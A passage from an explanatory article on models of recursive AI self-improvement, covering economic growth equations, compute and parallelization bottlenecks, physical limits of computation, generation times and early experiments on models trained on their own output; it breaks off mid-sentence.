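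Training an evaluator only on its own judgments also creates a closed loop. Li and colleagues repeatedly trained an AI judge on its own verdicts about the same set of answers. The judge grew harsher with each round until it rejected nearly everything, although each critique looked plausible. Using a different model as the judge may not fully solve the problem. In an exploratory test of 26 language models on sequences of digits, Zenil found that models from the same family deviated from the expected patterns more similarly than models from different families.

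Evaluators can improve when they have something to learn from. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026), researchers trained a verifier, froze it, then trained a second model to use its feedback. The second model's first-attempt success rate rose by about 30% in relative terms, even without the verifier's help. But its reward still depended on problems with known answers, so the result does not show that the method would work without them. For Chen and colleagues, the most consequential open question in that line of research is whether this kind of training escapes its own circularity.

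The question matters for a takeoff because AI research includes work that no program can grade, such as judging which research directions are worth pursuing. Chen and colleagues describe a benchmark of 1,099 research proposals that human reviewers had rated for soundness. Twelve leading models were consistently too optimistic about them. Training on real results could produce a better judge, but those results may take months to arrive and exist only for proposals that somebody tries. Nobody has yet established how much outside correction a self-improvement loop needs to keep improving.

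## Growth models of AI research

Economists have long asked whether new ideas make further ideas easier or harder to find. Their growth models cannot show what AI will be able to do, but they do give the exact strength at which a feedback loop overcomes diminishing returns. Most models of recursive self-improvement start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β).

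A is the stock of ideas. In models of AI it usually means algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when reaching a given level of capability takes half as much computing power. The left side is the speed at which A rises, L is the number of researchers, and δ is how productive each of them is.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make discoveries only 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β, which is above 0, reflects ideas becoming harder to find. Dividing the equation by A gives the growth rate of A, which is δ L^λ A^(−β) and therefore falls as A rises. If β is 0.4, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by 24%. A fixed research staff would keep making progress, but at a falling percentage rate. Jones explained the steady growth of modern economies by a growing population, which supplied more and more researchers.

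### When AI does the research

Suppose AI can do everything a human researcher does. The amount of research labour is then L = C·A, where C is the computing power that runs the AI researchers. Twice as many chips can run twice as many copies, and so can twice the efficiency. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ (C·A)^λ A^(1−β) = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If C stays fixed, the outcome depends on the exponent 1+λ−β. It is above one when λ is larger than β, which means the extra AI labour more than makes up for the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

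In the table, A starts at 1, and its initial growth rate would double it every year if that rate stayed constant. The first row has a fixed human staff, and the other three have AI researchers. λ is 0.6 in every row.

| Researchers | β | Exponent | Years to double A | Years to 1,000 times | Years to 1,000,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed human staff | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 54 | 902 |
| AI | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 22 | 107 |
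| AI | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 | 20 |
| AI | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.9 | 5.4 | 6.8 |

In the last row, A reaches infinity after 7.2 years. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari, 2025) gives the general formula. If A grows at least as fast as a·A^p, with p above one, it becomes infinite no later than A₀^(1−p) / (a(p−1)), where A₀ is its starting value. If A grows no faster than a·A^p, with p at most one and a bounded, it never reaches infinity in finite time. The equation must fail before A becomes infinite, but it could still be accurate over a large range of capability.

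The three AI rows differ little at first. The first doubling takes 13, 12 or 11 months, but the slowest case takes about sixteen times as long as the fastest to reach a millionfold increase in A.

The infinity also depends on the form of the equation. Under a slightly different rule, dA/dt = A log A, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at every date. The model also assumes that every improvement feeds back immediately, whereas in practice each round takes time.

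A more basic limitation is that A measures how much work the chips can do, not how intelligent the AI is. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore uses the name "efficiency explosion" and treats the model as something of a lower bound, since AI researchers could also work on making AI more intelligent. But the model is a lower bound only if AI can do all the research, as L = C·A assumes.

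The condition that λ exceeds β can be written as λ/β > 1. This ratio is the return to research, and it can be measured before AI does any research. If the number of researchers, L, grows steadily and A grows at a constant rate, then δ L^λ A^(−β) must be constant. That requires λ times the growth rate of L to equal β times the growth rate of A, so λ/β is the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

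Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, explain the ratio as the number of times output doubles when total past input doubles. If output doubles more than once, each doubling comes sooner than the last. World population grew this way for a long time, because more people thought of more ways to produce food. It was about 200 million in the year 0 and took 1,100 years to double, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. Population growth has since slowed. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill expect every such acceleration to end eventually, for example when it approaches a physical limit and the ratio falls below one.

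### The strength of a feedback loop

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which computer chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips. The chip industry has still needed ever more research effort to keep up its rate of progress. Whether such a loop makes progress accelerate depends on how strong it is.

Cunningham and colleagues measure the strength of feedback loops with elasticities, where an elasticity is the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in one input, with the other inputs held fixed. In a power law, the elasticity is the exponent, so in Jones's equation the elasticity of new discoveries to existing ideas is 1−β. Cunningham and colleagues draw AI research as a diagram, with arrows from each input to whatever it affects and an elasticity on each arrow. The strength of a loop is the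 product of the elasticities along it, and the total strength is the sum over all the loops.

Suppose AI research has two feedback loops. In the first, existing ideas affect new discoveries directly, with an elasticity of 0.6. The second runs through AI, where a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency raises AI capability by 0.8%, and a 1% rise in capability speeds up discovery by 0.4%. The second loop's strength is therefore 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, and the two loops total 0.92. Because the total is below one, the growth rate falls as algorithmic efficiency rises. A total of exactly one would give steady exponential growth. If AI becomes more useful to researchers and the 0.4 rises to 0.6, the total becomes 1.08 and growth accelerates without outside help. Jones's model with AI researchers is a special case in which the loops have strengths 1−β and λ.

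The rule applies only to a given moment, because elasticities can change as AI improves. A loop's strength is the product of the strengths of its arrows, so if one arrow's strength falls to zero, the loop's does too, however strong the other arrows are.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, expresses a closely related threshold as a reproduction number, like the average number of people each patient infects in an epidemic. In slightly changed notation,

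R = χa/h.

Here, a measures how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise later research productivity, and χ is the fraction of that benefit that survives testing, review and integration into the next system. The third term, h, measures how quickly further progress gets harder. If a is 3, χ is 0.5 and h is 1.2, then R is 1.25 and small gains grow from one development cycle to the next. If a backlog of human reviews reduces χ to 0.3, R falls to 0.75 and the gains fade.

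In Burtsev's simplest model, hiring researchers or buying chips speeds up progress but does not change R. A company could therefore progress very fast without being in a self-amplifying process, or could enter one before its results show any acceleration. A steep benchmark curve is not enough to tell whether a company is in such a process.

### Computing power for experiments

Jones's equation has only one kind of research input, labour. AI researchers also need chips to test their ideas, and a software improvement does not add chips. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, replace L with a measure of research effort, F, that combines labour L with computing power for experiments, K:

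F = [γ K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Economists call this a constant-elasticity-of-substitution function. The weight γ sets the importance of computing power, and the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, like cars and drivers, and a surplus of one cannot make up for a shortage of the other. When σ is above one, they are substitutes. At σ = 1, the formula does not apply directly, and F becomes the Cobb–Douglas function, K^γ L^(1−γ).

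The next table keeps K at 1, sets γ to one half, and increases only the amount of labour.

| Labour | Effort if σ = 0.5 | Effort if σ = 1 | Effort if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.00 | 1,000 | 250,000 |

If labour and experiments are complements, adding labour can at most double research effort. With λ at 0.6, even unlimited AI labour would make discoveries only 1.5 times as fast, while ideas kept getting harder to find. As labour grows, the elasticity of effort to labour falls towards zero, which stops the feedback loop through AI. If labour and experiments are substitutes, the elasticity rises towards one, and the shortage of experiments matters less and less.

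With the values that gave an explosion above, λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, the total strength approaches 0.6 if σ is below one, is 0.9 if σ equals one, and approaches 1.2 if σ is above one. An explosion therefore occurs only in the last case, where the inputs are substitutes. Whitfill and Wu show that with complements, an explosion requires a negative β, meaning that each discovery makes further percentage gains easier. They find this fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

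If research inputs are complements, they eventually stop an explosion, but they may not stop it early. When σ is 0.9 instead of 0.5, the same formula gives a limit on research effort of 512 times its starting level instead of twice, although getting near that limit would take an enormous amount of labour. Evidence that σ is below one would therefore show that a limit exists, but not that it is low enough to prevent a rapid takeoff.

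Whether labour can replace experiments is disputed. Better researchers can choose and design experiments more carefully, and can learn more from small ones. But many ideas that work in a small model fail in a large one, so researchers eventually have to run large, expensive tests.

Whitfill and Wu build the second view into another version of the model, in which progress depends on how many experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models. As those models grow, the same chips can run fewer such experiments. Better algorithms do not help, because they increase the effective computing power for experiments and for the largest models by the same factor. If researchers can draw reliable conclusions from experiments a thousandth of the size, they can run a thousand times as many, but a fixed advantage leaves the condition for an explosion unchanged. An AI that kept getting better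 at learning from small experiments could ease the bottleneck. The choice between the two versions matters a great deal, because Whitfill and Wu's data imply that the inputs to research are substitutes in the first and complements in the second.

### Human judgement

Research may also still need people to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. The formula L = C·A doesn't account for this, because it implies that enough copies of a weak researcher can always match a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects that, by this formula, enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

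Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, of which AI can do a share α. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution σ below one. Even with unlimited AI labour, the research effort of a human staff of size L cannot exceed

L / (1−α)^(1/(1−σ)).

If AI can do 90% of the tasks and σ is zero, so that no task can make up for another, effort can rise at most tenfold, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.5, it can rise at most a hundredfold. When AI can do 99% of the tasks, these limits rise to 100-fold and 10,000-fold. The limit set by human work therefore rises as AI becomes more capable, and an explosion is possible if it rises fast enough.

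In Tadepalli's model, a 1% rise in A increases the AI labour from each chip by η% and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do by μ%. A self-sustaining acceleration then requires both

λη > β and λμ > (1−σ)β.

If the first condition, efficiency, isn't met, AI learns new tasks but there is too little AI labour to do them all, because the same chips have to cover more of the work. The second condition is capability. Without it, the number of AI researchers multiplies, but unfinished work accumulates at the tasks only people can do. Exceeding one condition by a wide margin cannot make up for missing the other.

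With λ = 0.6, β = 0.4, η = 1 and σ = 0.5, the efficiency condition holds, and the capability condition requires μ to be above one third. Each tenfold rise in A must then remove at least 54% of the remaining human tasks. Research can accelerate this way without ever being completely automated, but only if μ stays constant. If the last tasks are much harder to automate than earlier ones, μ falls and the acceleration ends. If AI takes over every task, the human bottleneck disappears. The model also leaves out the computing power needed for training and experiments, and a shortage for either could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

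### Training compute and data

The effect of better algorithms on AI capability can also weaken. Models of AI progress often assume that capability depends on A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power used for training. Under this assumption, making algorithms a hundred times better raises capability as much as using a hundred times more chips, and capability can keep growing even if T is fixed.

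But some algorithms are only useful in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which capability is T multiplied by the smaller of A and T. If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing until the company obtains more chips. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress has favoured large training runs.

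That finding could mean that good algorithms need large runs, in which case a shortage of chips would stop the loop. It could also mean that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because their companies kept buying more chips. If the supply of chips stopped growing, people or AI systems would have a reason to look for methods that suit smaller runs. These explanations are hard to distinguish using past data because computing power grew throughout the period.

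A shortage of data would weaken the same arrow. The AI researcher Beren Millidge argues that much apparent algorithmic progress has come from better data. If so, faster work on algorithms alone may achieve less than past progress suggests. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering the text used in early training is probably a one-off gain, but that AI could help produce more of the exercises and tests used in later training. Anson Ho and colleagues, however, have argued that most algorithmic progress lets a model learn more from the same data, which would make a shortage less serious.

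### Narrow progress and growth spurts

A self-improvement loop can also accelerate without making AI better at much besides AI research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capability, which helps improve algorithms, from broad capability, which is useful in the rest of the economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back into research for the loop to accelerate.

How fast broad capability grows depends on how much algorithmic progress carries over to it. If algorithmic efficiency grows twice as fast, but each 1% gain raises broad capability by only half as much, broad capability grows no faster than before. This could happen if further progress in medicine or management needs data from the real world. Faster progress limited to coding and mathematics would still be valuable, and in some uses dangerous. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from far fewer examples,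 which could suddenly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

Uneven progress can also cause a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that ends when AI has improved the parts it is good at. Suppose training a model requires two processes, each costing 50 units of computing power, and AI can improve only the second. The costs add, so

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂,

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. Making the second process ten times as efficient reduces the total cost from 100 to 55, and making it a hundred times as efficient reduces it to 50.5. Overall efficiency can never more than double. At the start, a 1% improvement in the second process raises overall efficiency by 0.5%, but by the end it raises it by only 0.01%. The spurt stalls unless AI also learns to improve the first process.

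Burtsev reaches a similar result for a whole approach to building AI. Let x measure progress from 0 to 1, where 1 is the furthest the approach can reach, and suppose that h, the rate at which research gets harder, is 2/(1−x). If the feedback χa stays at 4, the reproduction number starts at 2, falls to 1 at x = 0.5, and approaches zero as x approaches 1. An invention that opens up a new approach can restart the process.

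### Feedback through the economy

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed supply of chips. In reality, better AI earns money, and its makers spend some of it on more chips, data and research. This can happen within one company long before it shows in national statistics. AI can also help design chips, and robots could one day build the factories that make them. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill treat software, chip technology and chip production as three feedback loops whose returns add up, so together they can cause an acceleration even if none could alone.

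Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, analyse such connections in a model of the whole economy. Automation strengthens two kinds of feedback loop. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research makes research in other fields more productive. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the combined strength of these loops outweighs diminishing returns.

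Two sectors can accelerate together even if each would slow down alone. Suppose a 1% improvement in software makes software progress 0.7% faster and chip progress 0.4% faster, while a 1% improvement in chips makes chip progress 0.7% faster and software progress 0.4% faster. Alone, each sector's growth rate would fall, because a 1% improvement speeds up its own progress by only 0.7%. When both improve by 1%, progress in each becomes 1.1% faster, so both growth rates rise. For sectors of unequal strength, growth accelerates if the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of elasticities exceeds one, and in this example it is 1.1.

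Burtsev applies the same mathematics to companies. If each company's own work gives it a reproduction number of 0.7, and improvements also spread between companies through publications, shared software and staff who change jobs, the industry as a whole can be self-amplifying even though no single company is. Researchers who measure only one company could therefore fail to notice that the industry has crossed the threshold.

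Explosive growth can require relatively little automation. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, calculate that growth becomes explosive when AI takes over 13% of the tasks in every sector. At 8%, the long-run growth rate of output only doubles. Automating a task in chip research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, because chip research has had much weaker diminishing returns than other fields.

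In a simple simulation based on recent trends in AI, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI takes over all software research and 5% of tasks elsewhere. The model reaches a singularity within six years.

Both the 13% threshold and the six-year result depend on the Cobb–Douglas function, where σ equals one. If AI's tasks have a weight of 5%, a millionfold increase in AI labour doubles output, and a further millionfold increase doubles it again, so the remaining human tasks never become a bottleneck. If tasks are complements (σ below one), the second increase adds almost nothing. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have argued that such bottlenecks would make AI-driven growth trail off.

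Davidson and colleagues agree that these bottlenecks are important, but show that growth can still be explosive if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough, much as in Tadepalli's model. They also warn that narrowly passing the threshold may have no dramatic effect for decades. In the first table, an exponent of 1.2 led to infinity after about seven years. With an exponent of 1.01 and the same starting growth rate, reaching infinity would take 144 years.

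## Ceilings and the time each round takes

Computation uses energy, space and time, so any model that predicts infinite growth must eventually fail. Whether physical limits could prevent a rapid takeoff depends on how far today's computers are from those limits and how quickly AI could approach them.

### The physical limits of computing

In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that a computer must release heat whenever it erases information. The minimum energy for one bit is

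E = kT ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so a computer can erase at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule. Ordinary chips erase information all the time. When an AND gate outputs 0, for example, its inputs could have been 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0, and nothing in the output shows which.

Comparing a chip with this limit requires an assumption about how many bits each arithmetic operation must erase. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough note from a research group that studies advanced AI, considers an operation that turns two 8-bit numbers into one. This erases about 8 bits, which the note rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. AI chips performed about 10¹³ operations per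 joule when the note appeared, so their efficiency was about 3.5 million times below the limit. Newer chips are more efficient, but a two- or threefold improvement still leaves a gap of more than a million times.

The result depends heavily on how many bits the chip is assumed to erase. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) also considers a pessimistic extreme in which every transistor erases a bit. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion cycles per second. If every transistor erased a bit in every cycle, the minimum power would be about 0.4 watts. The chip actually draws about 700 watts, less than 2,000 times as much. But this calculation assumes the H100's existing design, which has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it performs in a cycle. A more specialised circuit could do the same arithmetic with far fewer.

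CMOS, the technology behind today's chips, will probably reach its own limit much sooner. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated that it could become about 200 times as efficient as it was in 2023. A transistor needs 10 to 100 times Landauer's minimum to store a bit reliably, and charging the wires between transistors takes additional energy. Graphics chips, the main type used for AI, have doubled their efficiency about every 2.7 years. At that pace, CMOS would reach its limit in about 21 years, while closing the 3.5-million-fold gap would take almost 60.

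Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, in which each step's inputs can be reconstructed from its outputs. Nobody has built a practical reversible AI chip, and a more fundamental limit would apply even to one. In 1962 the mathematician Hans-Joachim Bremermann used mass-energy equivalence and the uncertainty principle to calculate that a kilogram of matter can process at most about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second. An H100 is more than 10³⁰ times slower. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd derives limits on speed and memory from the speed of light, quantum mechanics and gravity. He cautions against assuming such limits are unattainable, because working quantum computers have already reached some of them in a restricted setting.

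The speed of light mainly restricts how large a tightly connected computer can be. Light travels 16 centimetres during one clock cycle of an H100 chip, so no signal can cross a larger machine within a cycle. A signal to the opposite side of the Earth takes at least 67 milliseconds, or about 120 million cycles. A huge computer can work on many separate problems at once, but it has to wait for signals when one step depends on another.

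### How much room is left

Forethought uses effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for software quality, to measure how much room for improvement remains. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) translates the estimates into capability by counting each thousandfold increase in effective compute as one jump like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4, two of OpenAI's earlier models.

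| Source of improvement | Remaining room | Jumps like GPT-3 to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 10¹² | 4 |
| Chip technology | 10⁶ | 2 |
| Chip production, using solar power on Earth | 10⁵ | about 2 |
| Chip production, using all the Sun's energy | 10¹⁴ | about 5 |

The software estimate is the least certain. It starts from the guess that a person's learning over a lifetime takes about 10²⁴ operations, and assumes that a future leading model will need 10²⁹. Matching the brain's efficiency would then cut the operations needed by a factor of 10⁵. Forethought multiplies this saving by another 10⁴ to 10¹⁰, because an AI could have better data than a person gets and better algorithms than the brain's. The estimate treats each operation in an AI as being as useful as one in a brain, which nobody has established.

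The estimate for production on Earth is based on energy. AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity. Forethought thinks that share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power could increase the total energy supply about 3,000 times.

All these figures ignore diminishing returns and obstacles such as regulation, so progress could stop much earlier. But they suggest that physics alone is unlikely to prevent a rapid takeoff. Even if the software estimate is a million times too high, software could still improve a millionfold on existing chips.

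### Lower ceilings

Progress can also stop well short of the physical limits. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, lists several lower ceilings. The best possible silicon chip may be far below what physics allows, as the gap between 200 and 3.5 million illustrates. The best possible neural network may be far less capable than another kind of program on the same hardware. Training data may contain too little about some subjects, especially knowledge that people never put into words or that depends on context. The first AI in the process may also have flaws that stall progress before it reaches any of these ceilings.

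Intelligence has limits too. Even a perfect reasoner would have to run experiments to learn about the world, could lose a game if its opponent had a large enough advantage, and might be unable to predict a chaotic system. Ord criticises discussions that assume an intelligence explosion would continue until it produced a perfect reasoner. Explosions that begin from different systems could end at different levels of intelligence, some far below perfect rationality.

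AI could raise some of these ceilings by inventing a new kind of chip or learning algorithm, or by collecting the missing data. So even a low ceiling would prevent a rapid takeoff only if it took years to raise.

A standard model of growth towards a ceiling K shows how little warning there might be:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K.

Suppose capability starts at 1 and the ceiling is 1,000. At a capability of 10, growth is only 1% slower than it would be without a ceiling. It is 10% slower at 100 and 50% slower at 500. A company with noisy measurements could easily miss the slowdown until capability had risen a hundredfold.

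### Generation time

Self-improvement can have a speed limit as well as a ceiling, because a company has to design, train and test a model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time. He compares the cycle to the feedback between a microphone and a loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps. In AI development, each step could last months or years.

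Including these steps in a growth model can stop capability from reaching infinity in a finite time. Suppose capability, A, starts at 1 and grows continuously according to dA/dt = A², with time in years. It reaches infinity after one year. If improvements instead arrive once a year, and each round adds A² to A, the sequence is 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Capability still rises more than three-millionfold in five years, but it remains finite at every later date.

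Capability can become infinite only if infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Let Tₙ be the length of round n and ΔAₙ the capability it adds. Ord's theorem, published in August 2026, is this:

A reaches infinity in finite time if and only if ΣTₙ is finite and ΣΔAₙ is infinite.

If the rounds take infinitely long in total, only finitely many finish by any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, capability has a ceiling. If the total time is finite and the gains add up without limit, capability passes every finite level before that time runs out. Both conditions depend on the whole future of the process, so measurements over a limited period cannot settle whether they hold.

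A process can fail Ord's conditions and still be very dangerous. If round n takes 1/n years and raises capability by 50%, the total time, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … years, grows without limit, so capability never becomes infinite. But the process completes 30 rounds in four years, which multiplies capability by about 190,000. A process that does reach infinity can grow much more slowly over the same period. If round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n of the starting capability, capability becomes infinite after about 101 years but rises only about fivefold in the first four.

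An infinite average time between an AI's mistakes may also be less dramatic than it sounds. It would mean only that the AI had become 100% reliable at the tasks in question. Ord points out that the AI could still lack abilities those tasks don't require.

### Solomonoff's halving times

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, published a simple model of an infinite process in 1985. Computing speed doubles every two years, and AI takes over the research that makes this possible. Each doubling makes the AI researchers twice as fast, so they complete the next doubling in half the time. The rounds take

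2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years.

Speed also keeps doubling without limit, so both of Ord's conditions hold. The table compares this case with rounds that never get shorter and with rounds that cannot take less than six months.

| Rounds completed | Computing speed | Years if every round takes 2 years | Years if times keep halving | Years with a six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
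| 3 | 8 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 32 | 10 | 3.88 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 20 | 3.996 | 7 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 40 | just under 4 | 12 |

In the halving case, the twentieth round lasts two minutes. In that time the AI researchers would have to design a new generation of chips and have factories produce them. If each round takes at least six months, computing speed never reaches infinity, but it quadruples every year from the fourth round onwards.

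The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speeds do not have to double each round for the total time to be finite. If each round needs the same amount of work, all the rounds together take about 3.3 years when the nth generation of computers is n² times as fast as the first, but infinitely long when it is only n times as fast.

In practice, each doubling of computing speed has taken more research than the last, so the rounds would shorten more slowly than in these models. Ord also doubts that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero, because every kind of improvement seems to need some minimum time.

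### How short a round can be

Some kinds of AI self-improvement take much longer than others. Ord estimates that an AI could redesign its scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, in seconds, but that developing a better method of initial training takes months and replacing the machines that print the most advanced chips could take decades. The fastest kinds of improvement affect only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so their gains would probably run out quickly if the rest stayed the same.

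Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2025 that training a new leading model takes about three months. Getting a new chip technology into factories and producing enough chips takes many months, and building new factories takes years. The researchers expect that AI could shorten all these delays. The fastest rate they consider conceivable is a doubling of effective compute every day or so, about 100 times the recent pace.

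Davidson and colleagues base their argument for such a high speed partly on improvements after the initial training, some of which developers could implement and test within a day. For chip production, they point out that fruit flies, and therefore their brains, can double in number within days. This is weak evidence about factories, because a fly's brain cannot run arbitrary software as a chip can. Davidson and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the daily doubling as a theoretical possibility rather than a forecast.

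More capable AI may not shorten each round. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) notes that a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily make the next generation faster, and that rising validation costs may slow growth. A company could write a new training program in minutes and still need weeks to find out whether the resulting model is better and safe to use.

### From human speed to machine speed

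Ord combines a minimum generation time with a ceiling to describe how an explosion might unfold:

1. At first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. As AI takes over more of the work, each round gets shorter and the growth rate rises.
3. Once the rounds are as short as they can be, capability grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. Growth slows as capability approaches a ceiling, and eventually levels off.

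Growth is faster than exponential only in the second phase. Suppose every round doubles capability. The first round with AI takes twelve months, the next three take six months, three months and six weeks, and every round after that takes one month, the minimum. Capability rises 16-fold in the first 22.5 months and about 4,000-fold per year after that. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, and growth does not slow down before then, capability reaches the ceiling in just over three years. In this example, neither the ceiling nor the minimum round time prevents a rapid takeoff.

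The third phase is exponential only if each round multiplies capability by a fixed factor, which Ord considers quite plausible. If each one-month round instead added a fixed amount equal to the starting capability, reaching the same ceiling would take more than 80,000 years. A minimum generation time is therefore of little use for predicting the pace of progress without an estimate of what each round achieves.

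### Research that cannot run in parallel

AI could shorten each round by using more researchers at once, but only if they can divide the work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) objects that the standard growth equation ignores this condition and lets enough researchers make progress arbitrarily fast. Trammell gives the example of doubling a robot factory's productivity. No number of today's engineers could do this in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, and probably repeat the process several times.

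Trammell therefore adds "parallelization technology", the tools and methods that let researchers divide their work, do it at the same time and combine the results. Progress depends on whichever is scarcer, research inputs or the ability to use them together. If a company can run a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 productively, running 10 million won't help until coordination improves.

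Whether an explosion follows depends on how quickly this ability improves once AI does all the research. In Trammell's first case, it improves at least as fast as research inputs grow, and the standard model's result holds. In the second, it improves more slowly than research inputs but faster than technology as a whole, so an explosion still happens, but later. In the third, it improves just fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth. Automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

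The usual inference from past data is weaker in Trammell's model, where a return to research above one is necessary but not sufficient for an explosion after full automation. The result also depends on how quickly parallelization technology improves.

Parallel work is limited partly because some steps in an experiment depend on earlier ones. More chips allow more training runs at once, but they do not necessarily make each run faster. A company also could not avoid the sequence by trying every possible model at once. A model with ten trillion one-bit parameters has 2^(10 trillion) possible settings, and a device that stored them all using today's technology would be so large that light could not cross it within the age of the universe.

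Coordination is another obstacle. A million AI researchers are useful only if they avoid repeating one another's work and learn from one another's results. AI systems have some advantages, since new copies can start with the same knowledge and share complete records of their experiments. Trammell expects these advantages to produce a large one-time gain, but not to remove the limit. At present, copies of a model also tend to make similar mistakes. Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have developed quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr, whose views differed.

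*The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) goes further and argues that the insights behind new AI architectures are fundamentally serial, so adding AI researchers does not help to produce them. This prediction comes from a model rather than a measurement, and it seems too strong because different researchers can pursue different ideas at the same time. The paper also points out that an AI that thinks 100 times as fast as a person could fit a year of serial thought into a few days. Progress could then be fast in calendar time even if the AI needed as many steps as people would. However, by Amdahl's law, the time spent waiting for experiments would still limit the gain from faster thinking.

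Trammell does not conclude that these constraints will necessarily prevent or even delay an explosion, and researchers have barely studied how strong they are. He proposes giving ever larger teams of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much they achieve in a fixed time. Experimenters could then see when extra agents start to duplicate work, and whether better coordination tools postpone that point. *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, from Epoch AI, the research group where Trammell works, finds it plausible that AI would improve very quickly after full automation, because the known bottlenecks do not clearly seem strong enough to prevent it.

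Even Trammell's third case could be dangerous. In a July 2026 interview with the podcast host Rob Wiblin, Ord said that self-improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but his warning about a steady tenfold speed-up does not depend on one. According to Davidson and colleagues, better algorithms have recently made AI training about three times as efficient each year. Forethought estimates that software efficiency could improve by a factor of 10¹², which would take about 25 years at that rate, or two and a half years at ten times the speed.

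## Experiments with AI that improves AI

Small experiments have begun to measure how much AI systems gain by working on AI, which is an input to growth models. In many of these experiments, progress slows or stops. A plateau can have four causes: a fundamental limit, a model too weak to find the next improvement, a test that leaves no room for higher scores, or a part of the system that the experimenters kept fixed. An experimenter can check for the last three by substituting a stronger model, setting a harder test or making the fixed part editable. If progress resumes after one of these changes, the plateau was not caused by a fundamental limit.

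### Models trained on their own output

In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on a closed loop. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, used it to generate a training set for the next model, and repeated the process. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When the researchers kept a tenth of the original text in every round, quality fell only slightly.

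Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in the same year that developers do not throw away their real data. They compared two rules for a simple statistical model, linear regression. If each round's synthetic data replace the previous data, every round adds the same amount of error, so after 100 rounds the error is 100 times that of the first. If the new data join the old, round n adds only 1/n² as much, and the total never exceeds

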